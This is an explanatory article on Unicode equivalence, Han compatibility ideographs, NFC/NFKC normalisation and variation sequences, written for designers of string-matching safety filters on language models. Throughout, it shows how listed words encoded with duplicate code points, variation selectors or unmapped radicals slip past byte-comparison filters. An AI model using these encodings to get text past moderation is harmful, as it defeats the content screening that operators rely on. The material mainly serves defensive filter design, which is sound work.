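# Unicode equivalence, variant Han characters and string-matching safety filters for language models

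## Why can two characters that look the same be different to a computer?

Unicode is the international standard that assigns a number to each character in nearly all of the world's writing systems, so that computers can store and exchange text. The same written word can sometimes be stored as different sequences of numbers, so the standard also defines Unicode equivalence, a set of rules for when two different sequences count as the same text. This can happen with accented letters in European languages and with Han characters, which are used in written Chinese, Japanese (as kanji) and Korean (as hanja).

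This matters for the safety of language models, the systems behind chatbots, because companies screen what users type and what the models write. Some of their filters are classifiers, models trained to judge whether a text is harmful. Others are string filters, which block or flag any text containing a word or pattern on a list. A string filter is fast, takes little computing power and is easy to audit, but it matches only the character codes on its list. If someone writes a listed word with different codes that look the same, the filter lets it through, although a person can still read the word and a language model often recognises it too.

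### Code points, glyphs and bytes

Computers represent characters as numbers. The letter A is 65, an example from *About Unicode characters*, a help page on the Chinese Text Project, an online library of early Chinese writing. Unicode also assigns numbers to characters in other scripts, and calls each number a code point. By convention, people write code points as "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal (base 16), which uses the digits 0 to 9 and A to F. The Chinese character 不 ("not") is U+4E0D, or 19,981 in decimal.

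A character's shape, which typographers call a glyph, comes from the font, not from the code point. *General Structure*, the Unicode Consortium's chapter on the standard's design, makes this separation one of ten design principles. Unicode encodes characters and leaves glyphs to font makers. Two programs may display the same text quite differently and both comply with the standard, as long as a reader can make out what the writer intended.

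To save or send text, software also has to turn code points into bytes, units that each hold a value from 0 to 255. The usual method on the internet is UTF-8, which uses one byte for each basic English letter and three for any character between U+0800 and U+FFFF, a range that includes most everyday Han characters. For 不, it splits the sixteen binary digits of 4E0D into groups of four, six and six, then puts a fixed marker before each group to show whether the byte begins or continues a character, which gives E4 B8 8D.

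Unicode has a second 不, at U+F967. Put through the same procedure, it comes out with no byte in common with the first.

| | Ordinary 不 | Duplicate 不 |
|---|---|---|
| Code point | U+4E0D | U+F967 |
| Decimal value | 19,981 | 63,847 |
| UTF-8 bytes | E4 B8 8D | EF A5 A7 |

Suppose a filter's list contains only the harmless word 不同 ("different"), which UTF-8 encodes as the six bytes E4 B8 8D E5 90 8C. The filter checks at every position in a message whether the next six bytes equal those six. It finds a match when the word is written with the ordinary 不. If the message uses U+F967 instead, the word begins with EF rather than E4, so the comparison fails on the first byte and the filter finds no match.

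Comparing code points instead of bytes would not help, because the two methods give the same answer in UTF-8, where the byte sequence for one character never occurs within that of another. Older East Asian encodings allowed false matches of this kind. In Windows code page 932, used for Japanese, a search for the letter D can match the second byte of a two-byte character. The missed 不 is a different kind of error, which happens when the comparison works as its programmers intended.

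Ordinary search has the same trouble. The Chinese Text Project reports that a search for U+4E0D finds only the places where the text has that number and misses every 不 at U+F967. (The library's own remedy is to allow just one of the two in its database.)

### Han unification and the round trip

Unicode gives some characters more than one number, or code point, although its designers tried to avoid this. Their policy of Han unification gives a character shared by several languages a single code point. Chinese *zi*, Japanese *ji* and Korean *ja* are all written 字, at U+5B57. Critics worried that this would blur the languages together. The Unicode Consortium answers, in the standard's chapter on East Asian scripts, that nobody expects to tell from the letters c, h, a and t whether "chat" is the French word for a cat or the English word for a conversation.

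Unification also merges forms that vary a good deal in shape. The character for "bone", 骨, looks noticeably different in Chinese and Japanese typefaces, but all its forms are U+9AA8. Two characters normally share a code point if they have the same of what the standard calls abstract shape, meaning roughly the same components, with the same structure, in the same places. However, characters with unrelated histories and different meanings get separate code points even if they look alike. So do characters that already had separate codes in one of the national standards used as sources for Unicode.

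That last exception is the source separation rule, or round-trip rule, and it could leave forms of one character with many separate codes. For example, the 1990 Japanese standard JIS X 0208 had six codes for forms of the character for "sword". All six are historically related, and the Unicode Consortium says that two of them, U+5294 and U+5292, would probably have been merged based on their shapes. Because the Japanese standard encoded them separately, Unicode has all six, plus two more from Chinese standards.

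The rule was meant to make conversion reversible. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, East Asian text was stored in national encodings, and people would adopt Unicode only if they could convert a file to it and back without damage. An old Korean file, for example, might contain 不 under two different codes. If Unicode had offered only U+4E0D, both codes would have been converted to it, and there would have been no way to tell which one to restore when converting back, so the returned file could differ from the original. With a second code point, each Korean code has its own Unicode equivalent and the original can be restored exactly. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Han Unification History*, preserving every distinction in existing and proposed standards was an important principle of the first Unicode Han set, which grew out of databases at Xerox and Apple that merged in 1989.

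The Korean standard has two codes for 不 because Korean reads the character as *bul* in most words and as *bu* in some others. The national standard KS C 5601-1987, now KS X 1001, gave some characters a separate code for each reading, and it contains 268 such duplicates. The Unicode Consortium compares this to encoding the letter "a" five times, for its sounds in "hat", "able", "art", "father" and "adrift". The character with the most duplicates is probably 樂, which can mean "music" or "pleasure" and has three besides its ordinary code point. The Unicode Consortium's chart *CJK Compatibility Ideographs* (2025) lists U+F967 under the heading "Pronunciation variants from KS X 1001:1998", gives its position in the Korean standard and marks it as equivalent to U+4E0D.

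Unicode's name for an ordinary Han code point such as U+4E0D is a unified ideograph. A second code point that exists for the sake of conversion, such as U+F967, is a compatibility ideograph. Lunde (2026), in *Unicode Version 18.0 CJK Unified Ideographs*, counts 101,997 unified ideographs and 1,002 compatibility ideographs, about one for every hundred. Korea's readings account for only a quarter or so of them:

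| Older standard | Compatibility ideographs in Unicode |
|---|---|
| Taiwan, CNS 11643-1992 | 542 |
| South Korea, KS X 1001 | 270 |
| North Korea, KPS 10721-2000 | 106 |
| Japan, JIS X 0213 | 59 |
| Japan, a set of extra characters from IBM | 20 |
| Japan, the television standard ARIB STD-B24 | 3 |
| Taiwan, Big5 | 2 |

The Korean figure includes two characters that Unicode added later, after a correction to the conversion tables. IBM's set supplied 32 characters to the same block of code points, and twelve of them are not duplicates, although their official names begin with "CJK compatibility ideograph". Matching software that treats the whole block as duplicates will get those twelve wrong.

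Specialists have disagreed about whether the Korean duplicates were a mistake. Charles Muller, writing to a Korean studies mailing list in 2015, attributed them to an early Korean team's misunderstanding of the difference between a glyph, a character and a code point. Cheong (2015), in *unicode*, a reply on the same list, called that unfair because the committee had to accept the official encodings as it found them, and without guaranteed round-trip conversion "Unicode would have died at that point". The standard's account supports Cheong on the motive but differs on the mechanism. The committee left the Korean duplicates out of the source lists covered by the separation rule, and Unicode then gave them their own block solely so that Korean files would convert.

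Cheong notes that software vendors now use slightly different conversion tables, so converting a file to Unicode and back on another machine may alter it anyway. The guarantee has proved weaker than its authors hoped, but the duplicates are permanent because Unicode never removes a character or moves it to another number. The committee dropped the separation rule for new work in 1992. For most of the later compatibility ideographs, including all those from CNS 11643 and JIS X 0213, the Unicode Consortium says they "should not be used for any other purpose" than conversion, though nothing in the encoding enforces this. U+F967 in a message is therefore no proof of bad intent, since ordinary conversion of an old Korean document can introduce it.

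### Identical duplicates and visible variants

A filter's designer has to distinguish two situations in which characters "look the same". One is the Korean duplicates, which the Unicode Consortium describes as identical in shape to their ordinary counterparts. In *Equivalence, Mapping, and Normalization*, a tutorial for programmers, Dürst (2020) shows three of the code points for 樂 side by side and comments that they should look the same. In a font that follows the standard, a reader cannot tell U+4E0D from U+F967 by eye.

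Many of the Japanese and Taiwanese compatibility ideographs look slightly different from their ordinary counterparts. For example, the Japanese word for a shrine, 神社, is normally encoded as U+795E and U+793E, but each character has a duplicate from Japanese character sets, at U+FA19 and U+FA4C. In a typical Japanese font, the ordinary characters have the modern four-stroke element 礻 on the left, while the duplicates have the older five-stroke form, 示. A Japanese reader notices that the older form looks traditional but reads "shrine" either way. Because each character has two code points, the word can be encoded in four ways, and a filter that lists only the usual one will miss the other three.

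Visible variants also exist outside the compatibility blocks, as the sword example showed. Each of these variant characters is a separate unified ideograph, though readers may treat it as the same character as another. The differences can be tiny. ISO/IEC (2020), the edition of the international standard that Unicode is kept in step with, lists them by type: whether strokes overshoot, whether they touch, and whether a minor stroke is present, as in 呂 and 吕. Under the standard, some of these pairs count as the same inside a larger character but have separate code points when they stand alone, for reasons such as the source separation rule.

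The Chinese Text Project warns that two characters may look identical in one font and different in another. In many Korean fonts, for instance, the ordinary 神 also has the older element 示 on the left, which removes the difference a Japanese reader could see, but the two characters still have different numbers. The official chart carries a notice that its shapes are not prescriptive and that fonts vary considerably. Some fonts lack one character of a pair, and the reader may see an empty box instead, which at least reveals that the two are different.

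Characters that look different can also be the same to a computer. The Chinese and Japanese forms of 骨 can look like two different characters, but a filter matches both because they share the code point U+9AA8. A moderator who wants to know why a listed word got through therefore has to inspect the code points, which a screenshot doesn't show.

Unicode partly solves this problem with normalisation, the standard procedure for rewriting equivalent text as the same numbers. Lunde (2012), in *Stabilizing CJK Compatibility Ideographs through the use of Standardized Variants*, points out that normalisation always turns a compatibility ideograph into a unified one. Normalisation helps a filter only if it is applied before the text is compared, and it doesn't help with variants that Unicode regards as separate characters.

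A person and a string filter use different tests for whether two words are the same. A person reading 不同 or 神社 relies on shape, context and habit, and overlooks a duplicate code point or an old-fashioned stroke. The filter only compares the code points in the message with those on its list, and reports a match when they are equal. A listed word written with different code points can therefore get past the filter and still be readable.

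## Which Han characters does Unicode treat as equivalent, and how does normalisation merge them?

Unicode treats 1,002 Han characters as duplicates of others, and all four of its normalisation forms replace them. A filter needs only NFC, the form that much existing text is already in, to catch these duplicates. By historical accident, the characters' names share the word "compatibility" with a relation called compatibility equivalence, which NFC does not use, so programmers often assume that the filter needs the stronger form NFKC.

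### Two kinds of equivalence

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), the standard's annex on normalisation, describes two kinds of equivalence between characters or sequences of characters. Canonical equivalents represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same. For example, Ç can be a single code point or a C followed by a combining cedilla, which attaches to the letter before it. Compatibility equivalents also represent the same abstract character or characters, but may look or behave differently. The full-width Ａ used in East Asian typography is a compatibility equivalent of the ordinary A.

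Programs can't judge what counts as the same abstract character, so the standard also gives a test that programs can compute. Unicode's data files list a decomposition mapping for some characters, which replaces the character with one or more others. Each is either a canonical mapping or a compatibility mapping. To decompose a text fully, a program applies the mappings repeatedly until nothing changes, then puts any accents in a standard order.

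Write D(x) for the result of decomposing a text x with the canonical mappings only, and K(x) for the result with both kinds. The Unicode Consortium then defines the two relations as follows:

- x and y are canonically equivalent if D(x) = D(y).
- x and y are compatibility equivalent if K(x) = K(y).

All canonical equivalents are therefore compatibility equivalents too, but not the other way round.

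Unicode treats two Han characters as equivalent only if a mapping in its data files connects them, regardless of their shape. For example, the files map U+F967 to the ordinary 不 at U+4E0D, so the two are equivalent. If two characters look identical but no mapping connects them, normalisation keeps them apart. Software makers can adapt Unicode's sorting rules to a particular language, but not normalisation, so a filter designer who wants to merge more pairs has to do that in a separate step.

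### How the four forms work

The four forms differ in which mappings they use and in whether they put characters back together afterwards.

| Form | Mappings used | Recomposes afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | Canonical | No |
| NFC | Canonical | Yes |
| NFKD | Canonical and compatibility | No |
| NFKC | Canonical and compatibility | Yes |

(The K stands for "compatibility", since C already stood for "composition".)

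Most steps of normalisation leave Han characters unchanged, so a Latin letter is a better example. Suppose someone types ḋ, a d with a dot above, followed by a combining dot below. The text then contains two code points, U+1E0B and U+0323.

1. **Decompose.** The program replaces ḋ with its parts, which leaves a plain d, a dot above and a dot below.
2. **Order the marks.** Every character has a number called its combining class. It is 230 for the dot above, 220 for the dot below and 0 for ordinary letters and all Han characters. The program swaps two neighbours whenever the first has a higher class than the second and neither class is 0. Here 230 is higher than 220, so the dot below moves in front of the dot above. NFD and NFKD stop at this point.
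3. **Recompose.** For NFC and NFKC, the program goes through the text from left to right. For each character it looks back to the nearest earlier one with class 0, and checks whether Unicode has a single character equivalent to the pair. It does for d with a dot below (ḍ, U+1E0D), so the program merges them. There is no single character for ḍ with a dot above, so that dot stays separate.

The result is ḍ followed by a dot above. The dots are sorted so that typing them in the opposite order gives the same result. During recomposition, a mark can't join its letter if another mark of the same or a higher class, or another character of class 0, stands between them.

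For Han characters, NFC amounts to a lookup table with 1,002 entries. Decomposition replaces a compatibility ideograph with a unified one, which has no further mapping. The ordering step moves nothing because every Han character has a combining class of 0, and recomposition changes nothing because Han characters don't combine with their neighbours.

A canonical mapping from one character to a different single character is a singleton decomposition. All 1,002 Han mappings are singletons, and the algorithm never reverses a singleton. Outside Han, the standard example is the ångström sign at U+212B. It maps to the Scandinavian letter Å at U+00C5, which breaks down into A and a ring. NFC recombines the A and the ring as U+00C5, never as U+212B.

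Reversing a singleton would often be impossible. The three Korean duplicates of 樂 (U+F914, U+F95C and U+F9BF) all become U+6A02, so the normalised text doesn't show which one the writer used, or whether the writer used a duplicate at all.

### Why "compatibility" ideographs have canonical mappings

A Unicode compatibility character does not necessarily have a compatibility decomposition. In 2010, someone on a mailing list argued that U+FA47, a duplicate of the 漢 in the Chinese word for "Han character", must have a compatibility mapping because it was a compatibility character. Another member called this a "faulty syllogism". *Every character has a story #32* (Kaplan, 2010) includes the explanation that followed from Ken Whistler, who maintains the annex on normalisation. Whistler complained that however often he repeated the point, people would "just assume 'compatibility character' implies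 'compatibility decomposition'".

Unicode first printed the mappings in June 1992, before it formally defined canonical and compatibility decomposition in 1996. They appeared as a list of which "real" Han character each duplicate stood for, with some entries off by one. Unicode's designers regarded all the duplicates as products of older standards that hadn't followed the unification rules. The first approved definition of NFC came in July 1999. In March 2001 Unicode froze the normalisation algorithm, and after that nobody could reclassify the mappings.

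Another contributor to the discussion blamed a design flaw, saying that people hadn't expected NFC to become so widespread when Unicode chose the type of mapping. Whistler agreed about the flaw but not the cause, since NFC didn't exist when the first mappings were made. By his account, the original designers expected a single system to convert old text to Unicode and back, and to normalise only when that was safe. Users later wanted duplicates to survive being passed through many different systems, and wanted plain text to preserve small differences in the shapes of characters.

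Merging works well for the Korean duplicates, which should look exactly like the ordinary characters, as canonical equivalents are meant to. It works less well for many of the Japanese and Taiwanese ones. For example, normalising U+FA19, the older form of 神, can visibly change the text. Lunde therefore proposed in 2012 to record such shapes with variation sequences, which normalisation doesn't alter.

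This history makes matching easier for a filter that only compares text. If the mappings had been of the compatibility type, NFC would have left the older 神 unchanged, and a filter would have needed NFKC to match it.

### Where the number 1,002 comes from

The main block of compatibility ideographs runs from U+F900 to U+FAFF, and Unicode has assigned 472 of its 512 positions. Twelve of those characters, from IBM's set, are unified ideographs, which leaves 460 compatibility ideographs. A supplementary block holds 542 more from a Taiwanese standard, at U+2F800 to U+2FA1D.

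472 − 12 + 542 = 1,002

Lunde's tables for Unicode 18.0, from September 2026, give the same two figures, 460 and 542. The total hasn't changed since 2012, when Unicode 6.1 added the last two characters, both Korean. The Unicode Consortium's draft release notes, *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026), list 13,047 new characters, none of which are compatibility ideographs. A normalisation library with data from Unicode 6.1 or later should therefore cover the whole class.

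The Unicode Consortium marks each of the twelve exceptions in its list of character names as "a CJK unified ideograph" and gives it no mapping. For example, all four normalisation forms leave U+FA11 (﨑), a variant of a character common in Japanese surnames, unchanged. They replace the characters on either side of it, U+FA10 and U+FA12, because those are duplicates.

A filter can use Unicode's data files to tell the duplicates from the exceptions. They give every code point a "quick check" value of Yes, No or Maybe for each normalisation form. No means that the code point can never occur in text of that form, and all 1,002 duplicates have that value for NFC. A program can therefore detect them in one pass and rewrite only the messages that need it. The Unicode Consortium says this is much faster than normalising every string, and that only a small percentage of strings need further checking.

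### 神社 before and after NFC

The table gives the UTF-8 bytes for the four encodings of 神社 ("shrine").

| Code points | Bytes before NFC | Bytes after NFC |
|---|---|---|
| U+795E U+793E | E7 A5 9E E7 A4 BE | E7 A5 9E E7 A4 BE |
| U+FA19 U+FA4C | EF A8 99 EF A9 8C | E7 A5 9E E7 A4 BE |
| U+795E U+FA4C | E7 A5 9E EF A9 8C | E7 A5 9E E7 A4 BE |
| U+FA19 U+793E | EF A8 99 E7 A4 BE | E7 A5 9E E7 A4 BE |

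After NFC, a filter that lists the ordinary spelling finds all four. NFD, NFKC and NFKD would have produced the same bytes.

The filter has to normalise its own list as well. Suppose a moderator copies 神社 from an old document, and the resulting list entry contains U+FA19 but looks correct on screen. If the filter normalises the messages but not the list, that entry can never match anything, because no normalised message contains U+FA19.

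Two different duplicates can also merge into one character. The Japanese standard JIS X 0213 has neighbouring codes for two forms of 艹, the "grass" element at the top of many characters for plants. Unicode encodes these forms as U+FA5D and U+FA5E and maps both to U+8279, so normalisation reduces three code points to one.

The merged characters can come from different countries. U+F996, a Korean duplicate of 練 ("to practise"), and U+FA57, a Japanese one, both become U+7DF4, so a filter needs only one list entry to cover text converted from either country's old encodings.

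The replacement is always one character for one character, so a match found in the normalised text is at the same character position in the original. Byte positions can shift, however. In UTF-8, U+2F800 takes four bytes and its replacement, U+4E3D, takes three, while U+FA6C takes three bytes and its replacement takes four. Software that highlights a match in the original message therefore can't rely on byte positions from the normalised copy.

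### What NFKC adds

NFKC does nothing extra for compatibility ideographs, but it merges several other kinds of character that occur in East Asian text.

Kangxi radicals are the 214 elements under which traditional Chinese dictionaries group their entries. Unicode gives them separate code points for use as dictionary headings, although most look the same as ordinary characters. The radical at U+2F70, for instance, looks like 示 ("to show"), which is U+793A. Unicode treats the two as compatibility equivalents, so NFKC converts the radical to the ordinary character but NFC leaves it unchanged.

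Full-width and half-width forms date from older systems that gave each character one or two columns of the screen. Full-width Latin letters fill the same square as a Han character, and half-width katakana, the Japanese characters used mainly for foreign words, are narrower than usual. NFKC converts both to their ordinary forms.

Squared characters fit a whole word into the space of one character. For example, ㌀ (U+3300) is a single code point for the Japanese word アパート ("apartment"), and NFKC expands it to four ordinary katakana. NFKC also removes the circles from circled characters, so ㊙, the sign for "secret", becomes 秘. It never does the reverse, so it won't turn アパート into ㌀.

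The table shows what each form produces for one example of each class.

| Class | Original | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility ideograph | U+FA19 | U+795E | U+795E | U+795E | U+795E |
| Unified ideograph in the same block | U+FA11 | U+FA11 | U+FA11 | U+FA11 | U+FA11 |
| Kangxi radical | U+2F70 | U+2F70 | U+2F70 | U+793A | U+793A |
| Full-width letter | U+FF21 | U+FF21 | U+FF21 | U+0041 | U+0041 |
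| Half-width katakana | U+FF76 | U+FF76 | U+FF76 | U+30AB | U+30AB |
| Squared word | U+3300 | U+3300 | U+3300 | U+30A2 U+30D1 U+30FC U+30C8 | U+30A2 U+30CF U+309A U+30FC U+30C8 |
| Voiced katakana | U+30AC | U+30AC | U+30AB U+3099 | U+30AC | U+30AB U+3099 |
| Korean syllable | U+AC00 | U+AC00 | U+1100 U+1161 | U+AC00 | U+1100 U+1161 |

The squared word has five code points in NFKD rather than four because パ (*pa*) splits into ハ (*ha*) and a small circle.

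NFC and NFKC handle Japanese voicing marks differently. The katakana ガ (*ga*) is カ (*ka*) with two small strokes that mark the consonant as voiced. It can be encoded as a single code point, or as an ordinary or half-width カ followed by an ordinary or half-width mark, which makes five spellings in all. NFC merges only the single code point and the fully ordinary pair, leaving four different strings. NFKC turns all five into the same ガ.

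NFKC and NFKD erase distinctions that sometimes carry meaning, and the Consortium warns that they "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". A filter that only needs to catch compatibility ideographs can avoid the problem by using NFC.

### Guarantees, and where they stop

The Unicode Consortium calls uniqueness by far the most important design goal of normalisation. Canonically equivalent strings have the same NFC and the same NFD, and compatibility equivalent strings have the same NFKC and the same NFKD. A filter that normalises both its list and the message to the same form can therefore still compare bytes.

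Normalisation is also idempotent, so a second pass with the same form changes nothing. If several programs normalise a text in turn with different forms, the result is the same as a single pass with one form. That form is a K form if any of the programs used one, and a composed form if the last program used one. For example, if one program applies NFKC and the next applies NFC, the result is NFKC, because the second program cannot restore what the first one erased.

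Since Unicode 4.1, released in 2005, the Consortium has guaranteed that a string's normalised form will be the same in any two versions of the standard that include all its characters. A library leaves a code point unchanged if it is missing from the library's Unicode data. For example, Unicode 6.1 added the Korean duplicate U+FA2E. A library with Unicode 6.0 data leaves it in place, while a newer one replaces it with U+90DE, so two programs can normalise the same message differently. The standard also defines a stricter procedure that stops with an error when it encounters an unknown character.

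Unicode now keeps even mistaken mappings, with rare exceptions. Korea's code for 郞, a character meaning "young man", originally converted to U+F92C, but U+F92C normalises to 郎, a slightly different form. Unicode kept that mapping and added a new duplicate, U+FA2E, which normalises to 郞, and the official conversion now uses U+FA2E. An old file can therefore normalise to 郎 or 郞 depending on when someone converted it, and no normalisation form merges those two.

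Unicode corrected six Han mappings before the stricter guarantee began. The Unicode Consortium's data file *NormalizationCorrections-18.0.0.txt* (2026) lists the old and new value of each, and most were typing errors. The mapping for U+F951, a duplicate of 陋 ("narrow"), had one wrong digit, U+96FB instead of U+964B, so software that followed it would have turned the character into 電 ("electricity"). Unicode 3.2 fixed this mapping, and Unicode 4.0 fixed the other five, all minor variants from parts of a Taiwanese standard that never saw commercial use. The corrections should matter only to someone running very old software.

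If a program normalises two pieces of text separately and then joins them, the result may not be normalised, whichever of the four forms it used. This can't happen at a boundary between two Han characters, because the replacement for a Han character doesn't depend on its neighbours. U+FA19, for example, always becomes U+795E. A program could therefore normalise a purely Chinese text one character at a time and get the right answer.

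In Japanese, however, one piece may end with カ and the next begin with a combining voicing mark. Each piece is in NFC on its own, but the joined text contains U+30AB U+3099, which NFC combines into the single code point U+30AC (ガ). A filter that lists a word with ガ would miss that word in the joined text.

Korean has the same problem on a larger scale. Its alphabet, Hangul, groups letters into square syllables. Unicode has a code point for each of the 11,172 modern syllables, and others for the separate letters, or jamo. NFC finds the syllable by arithmetic. It numbers the first consonant (L) and the vowel (V) from 0, and the final consonant (T) from 1, with 0 for a syllable that has none. Then it computes

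syllable = AC00 (hexadecimal) + (L × 21 + V) × 28 + T

For 한 (*han*), L is 18, V is 0 and T is 4. The sum is 44,032 + 10,584 + 4 = 54,620, which is U+D55C. If a program receives the letters in two pieces, *h* in one and *an* in the other, it can't do this calculation on either piece. If the split falls before the final consonant instead, the first piece correctly normalises to 하 (*ha*), a complete syllable, and the *n* arrives too late to be combined with it.

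Using NFD wouldn't solve this for a filter that searches for words inside longer text. In NFD, 하 is the first two code points of 한, so a search for 하 would match part of every 한, even though a Korean reader sees a different syllable. In NFC, each of these syllables has its own single code point, so the false match doesn't occur.

A program can fix joined text by normalising again around the join. It looks back from the join to the last character that following text can't affect, and forward to the first one that preceding text can't affect, and normalises only what lies between. It can also use the quick-check values. In NFC, the combining voicing mark and the Korean vowels have the value Maybe, which means the program has to look at the neighbouring characters before it decides whether the text is normalised.

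## Which look-alike and variant characters does normalisation leave apart?

Even NFKC leaves apart many characters that a reader would take to be the same. Some are ordinary characters followed by an invisible code, and a few are duplicates that Unicode encoded by mistake. Many more are variant characters, such as 學 and 学 ("to study"), which Unicode has always treated as separate. Unicode publishes data on most of these differences, but the data is spread across several files made for different purposes, and some are incomplete.

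### Variation sequences

A variation selector is an invisible code point that specifies a particular shape for the character before it. The two together form a variation sequence. In 2012, Lunde proposed using these sequences for the compatibility ideographs, because normalisation erases the distinctions those characters exist to preserve. Many products and protocols routinely normalise text, and Lunde argued that only a completely closed system could guarantee that text would not be normalised.

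His proposal gave each of the 1,002 compatibility ideographs a sequence consisting of the ordinary character followed by one of three selectors, U+FE00 to U+FE02. Unicode adopted all of them in version 6.3, in 2013. The older form of 神 became U+795E U+FE00, and the older form of 社 became U+793E U+FE00. Where an ordinary character has several duplicates, each has a different selector. For example, the two forms of the "grass" element that normalisation reduces to U+8279 are U+8279 U+FE00 and U+8279 U+FE01. Even the Korean duplicate of 不, which should look identical to the ordinary character, has a sequence, because Lunde also wanted text to convert to an older encoding and back without loss.

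Normalisation leaves a sequence alone because neither part of it has a mapping. The selector's combining class is 0, so the program doesn't move it either. This gives 神社 ("shrine") a third kind of encoding, which behaves differently from the first two:

| Encoding | Before NFC | After NFC | Does a filter that lists 神社 find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary characters | U+795E U+793E | U+795E U+793E | Yes |
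| Duplicates | U+FA19 U+FA4C | U+795E U+793E | Yes |
| Variation sequences | U+795E U+FE00 U+793E U+FE00 | U+795E U+FE00 U+793E U+FE00 | No |

The listed word is U+795E followed directly by U+793E, but the third encoding has U+FE00 between them. The comparison fails because the three bytes for 神 are followed by EF B8 80 instead of E7 A4 BE. It also fails after NFKC normalisation. The selector at the end of the word would not prevent a match on its own, because the two listed characters would still be adjacent.

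Variation selectors can appear in a text for harmless reasons. Lunde suggested that software convert compatibility ideographs to variation sequences, at first with a separate program and later as part of the conversion from older encodings. He also expected fonts and input methods to support these sequences. A message may therefore contain U+FE00 because a program added it to preserve the form of a compatibility ideograph.

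### The Ideographic Variation Database

Lunde's sequences are standardised, meaning they are part of the Unicode Standard itself. The Unicode Consortium's *StandardizedVariants.txt* (2025) is the official data file for such sequences. Other sequences come from the Consortium's *Ideographic Variation Database*, a registry of shapes that particular groups of users need, with Lunde as its registrar.

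Under the Unicode Consortium's (2026) registry rules, an ideographic variation sequence consists of a Han character or other ideograph and one of 240 selectors, from U+E0100 to U+E01EF. The character must have no decomposition, because normalisation could otherwise replace it and leave the selector attached to a different character. Scholars, governments and publishers have different needs, so each can register its own collection of shapes. The public has at least 90 days to comment, and then the registrar permanently assigns a selector to each shape.

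The Consortium illustrates the need with an invented sentence about a Ms Ashida from the town of Ashiya. Both names begin with 芦 (U+82A6), which has several acceptable shapes. Any of them will do for the surname, but the town's name customarily has an older one. A writer who wants to keep that shape in plain text can put a selector after the 芦 in the town's name. A filter that lists 芦屋 (Ashiya) would then miss the town, although the writer used the registry as intended.

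The selector for an older form varies by character and by collection. In Adobe-Japan1, one of the registered collections, the older 神 is U+795E U+E0100 but the older 社 is U+793E U+E0101. Another collection, Hanyo-Denshi, uses U+E0103 for both. Lunde's tables list five encodings for each character: these two sequences, the ordinary code point, the duplicate and the standardised sequence. The word 神社 therefore has 5 × 5 = 25 encodings. NFC merges only the duplicates with the ordinary code points, which leaves 4 × 4 = 16 different strings. A filter that lists 神社 matches the four with no selector after 神 and misses the other twelve.

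Software that doesn't support a sequence should ignore the selector and show the ordinary character, so a reader may not be able to tell that the selector is there. The registered shape has to be one that the ordinary character could already have, although the Unicode Consortium has relaxed this rule a little, for example for rarely used characters that people generally accept as variants. A selector therefore normally changes how a word looks without changing which word it is.

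### Duplicates encoded by mistake

Unicode has sometimes accidentally given one character two ordinary code points. U+439B is an exact duplicate of U+3588, and U+39B3 of U+363D. All four are unified ideographs in Extension A, a block of 6,592 rare characters, most of them added in 1999. No mapping connects the two code points in either pair, so normalisation leaves them distinct. Jenkins (2019), in *Unihan Ad Hoc Report on Variant Changes*, attributes many of the separately encoded duplicates to the source separation rule and the others to "simple clerical errors".

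Unicode can't fix such an error by adding a mapping, because it guarantees that normalised text will stay the same. A filter that should treat the two characters as equal needs its own rule. The risk is small, because hardly any listed word will contain a character this rare.

Unicode also made the opposite mistake of merging ten characters with others, and in 2020 it gave the ten their own code points in Extension A. Older text presumably still uses the old code points, so the same character may be encoded differently depending on the document's age.

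### Radicals without a mapping

NFKC converts the Kangxi radicals, but it changes only two of the 115 characters in Unicode's second block of radicals, the CJK Radicals Supplement. The remaining 113 have no compatibility mapping. The block consists mostly of simplified radicals and the shapes that radicals take inside larger characters.

The radical for wheat appears in both blocks. *Augmenting data for CJK Radicals and Strokes* (Davis, 2015) matches the traditional form, U+2FC6, to the ordinary character 麥 (U+9EA5) and cites NFKC as one source for the match. The simplified form, U+2EE8, looks like the ordinary 麦 (U+9EA6), but for this pair the paper cites only Unicode's radical list, sorting data and character names list. A filter that lists the word 小麦 ("wheat") will therefore miss it when it is written with U+2EE8, even after NFKC.

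Unicode keeps radicals separate because they are symbols for parts of characters, and some have no obvious whole character to match. Davis found no counterpart for U+2E80, the radical "repeat". For the "foot" radical at U+2ECA, the list of names gave 足, the ordinary character for "foot", but he thought a rarer character with the narrow shape was a better match and asked for expert review.

He also asked for a complete, machine-readable list. Unicode now has a file for this purpose, *EquivalentUnifiedIdeograph.txt*. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Han Database (Unihan)* (2026), the file is mainly used to work out a radical's stroke count and its place in a dictionary index, but the Consortium also recommends it as a source of data on look-alikes. A filter can use the file for matching, but only in a separate step.

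### Variants in the Unihan database

Unihan is Unicode's database of Han character data, including readings, meanings and variants. The Unicode Consortium compares characters on three axes: *x* for meaning, *y* for abstract shape and *z* for style. 說 ("to speak") and 貓 ("cat") differ in meaning. 貓 and 猫 both mean "cat" and sound the same, but have different components on the left, so they differ in abstract shape. 說 and 説 share a meaning, sound and abstract shape, and differ only in the style of a few strokes.

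Z-variants are characters that differ only in style. Under the unification rules they should share a code point, but some have separate ones. Unihan records these exceptions in its kZVariant field, which is also the natural place to record exact duplicates such as U+439B and U+3588.

The Unihan field kSemanticVariant connects characters with the same meaning but different abstract shapes, such as 兎 and 兔, which both mean "rabbit". Another field, kSpecializedSemanticVariant, connects characters whose meanings only overlap. For example, 丼 can replace 井 when it means "well", but it can also mean a bowl of food. A filter that treated 丼 and 井 as equal would sometimes match the wrong meaning.

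Dictionaries don't always agree about these relations, and many entries name their source dictionaries. The entry for U+792E names three. All three list one of the character's variants, two list a second, and only one lists a third. Anyone building a matching table from this field therefore has to decide how much agreement to require.

People can also disagree about how to apply the three axes. Jenkins points out that the model assumes any two reasonable people will nearly always agree on whether a pair differs in meaning, shape or style. He called this assumption "perhaps naïve" after a quarter of a century of work by the international group that reviews new Han characters. The variant fields are therefore less dependable than the decomposition mappings, which give a program one fixed answer.

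### Simplified and traditional forms

Mainland China and Singapore write Chinese with simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. The field **kSimplifiedVariant** gives a character's simplified form or forms, and **kTraditionalVariant** gives its traditional ones. For example, the simplified form of 書 ("book") is 书, and the traditional form of 学 is 學. Most characters, such as 井, are the same in both systems and have neither field.

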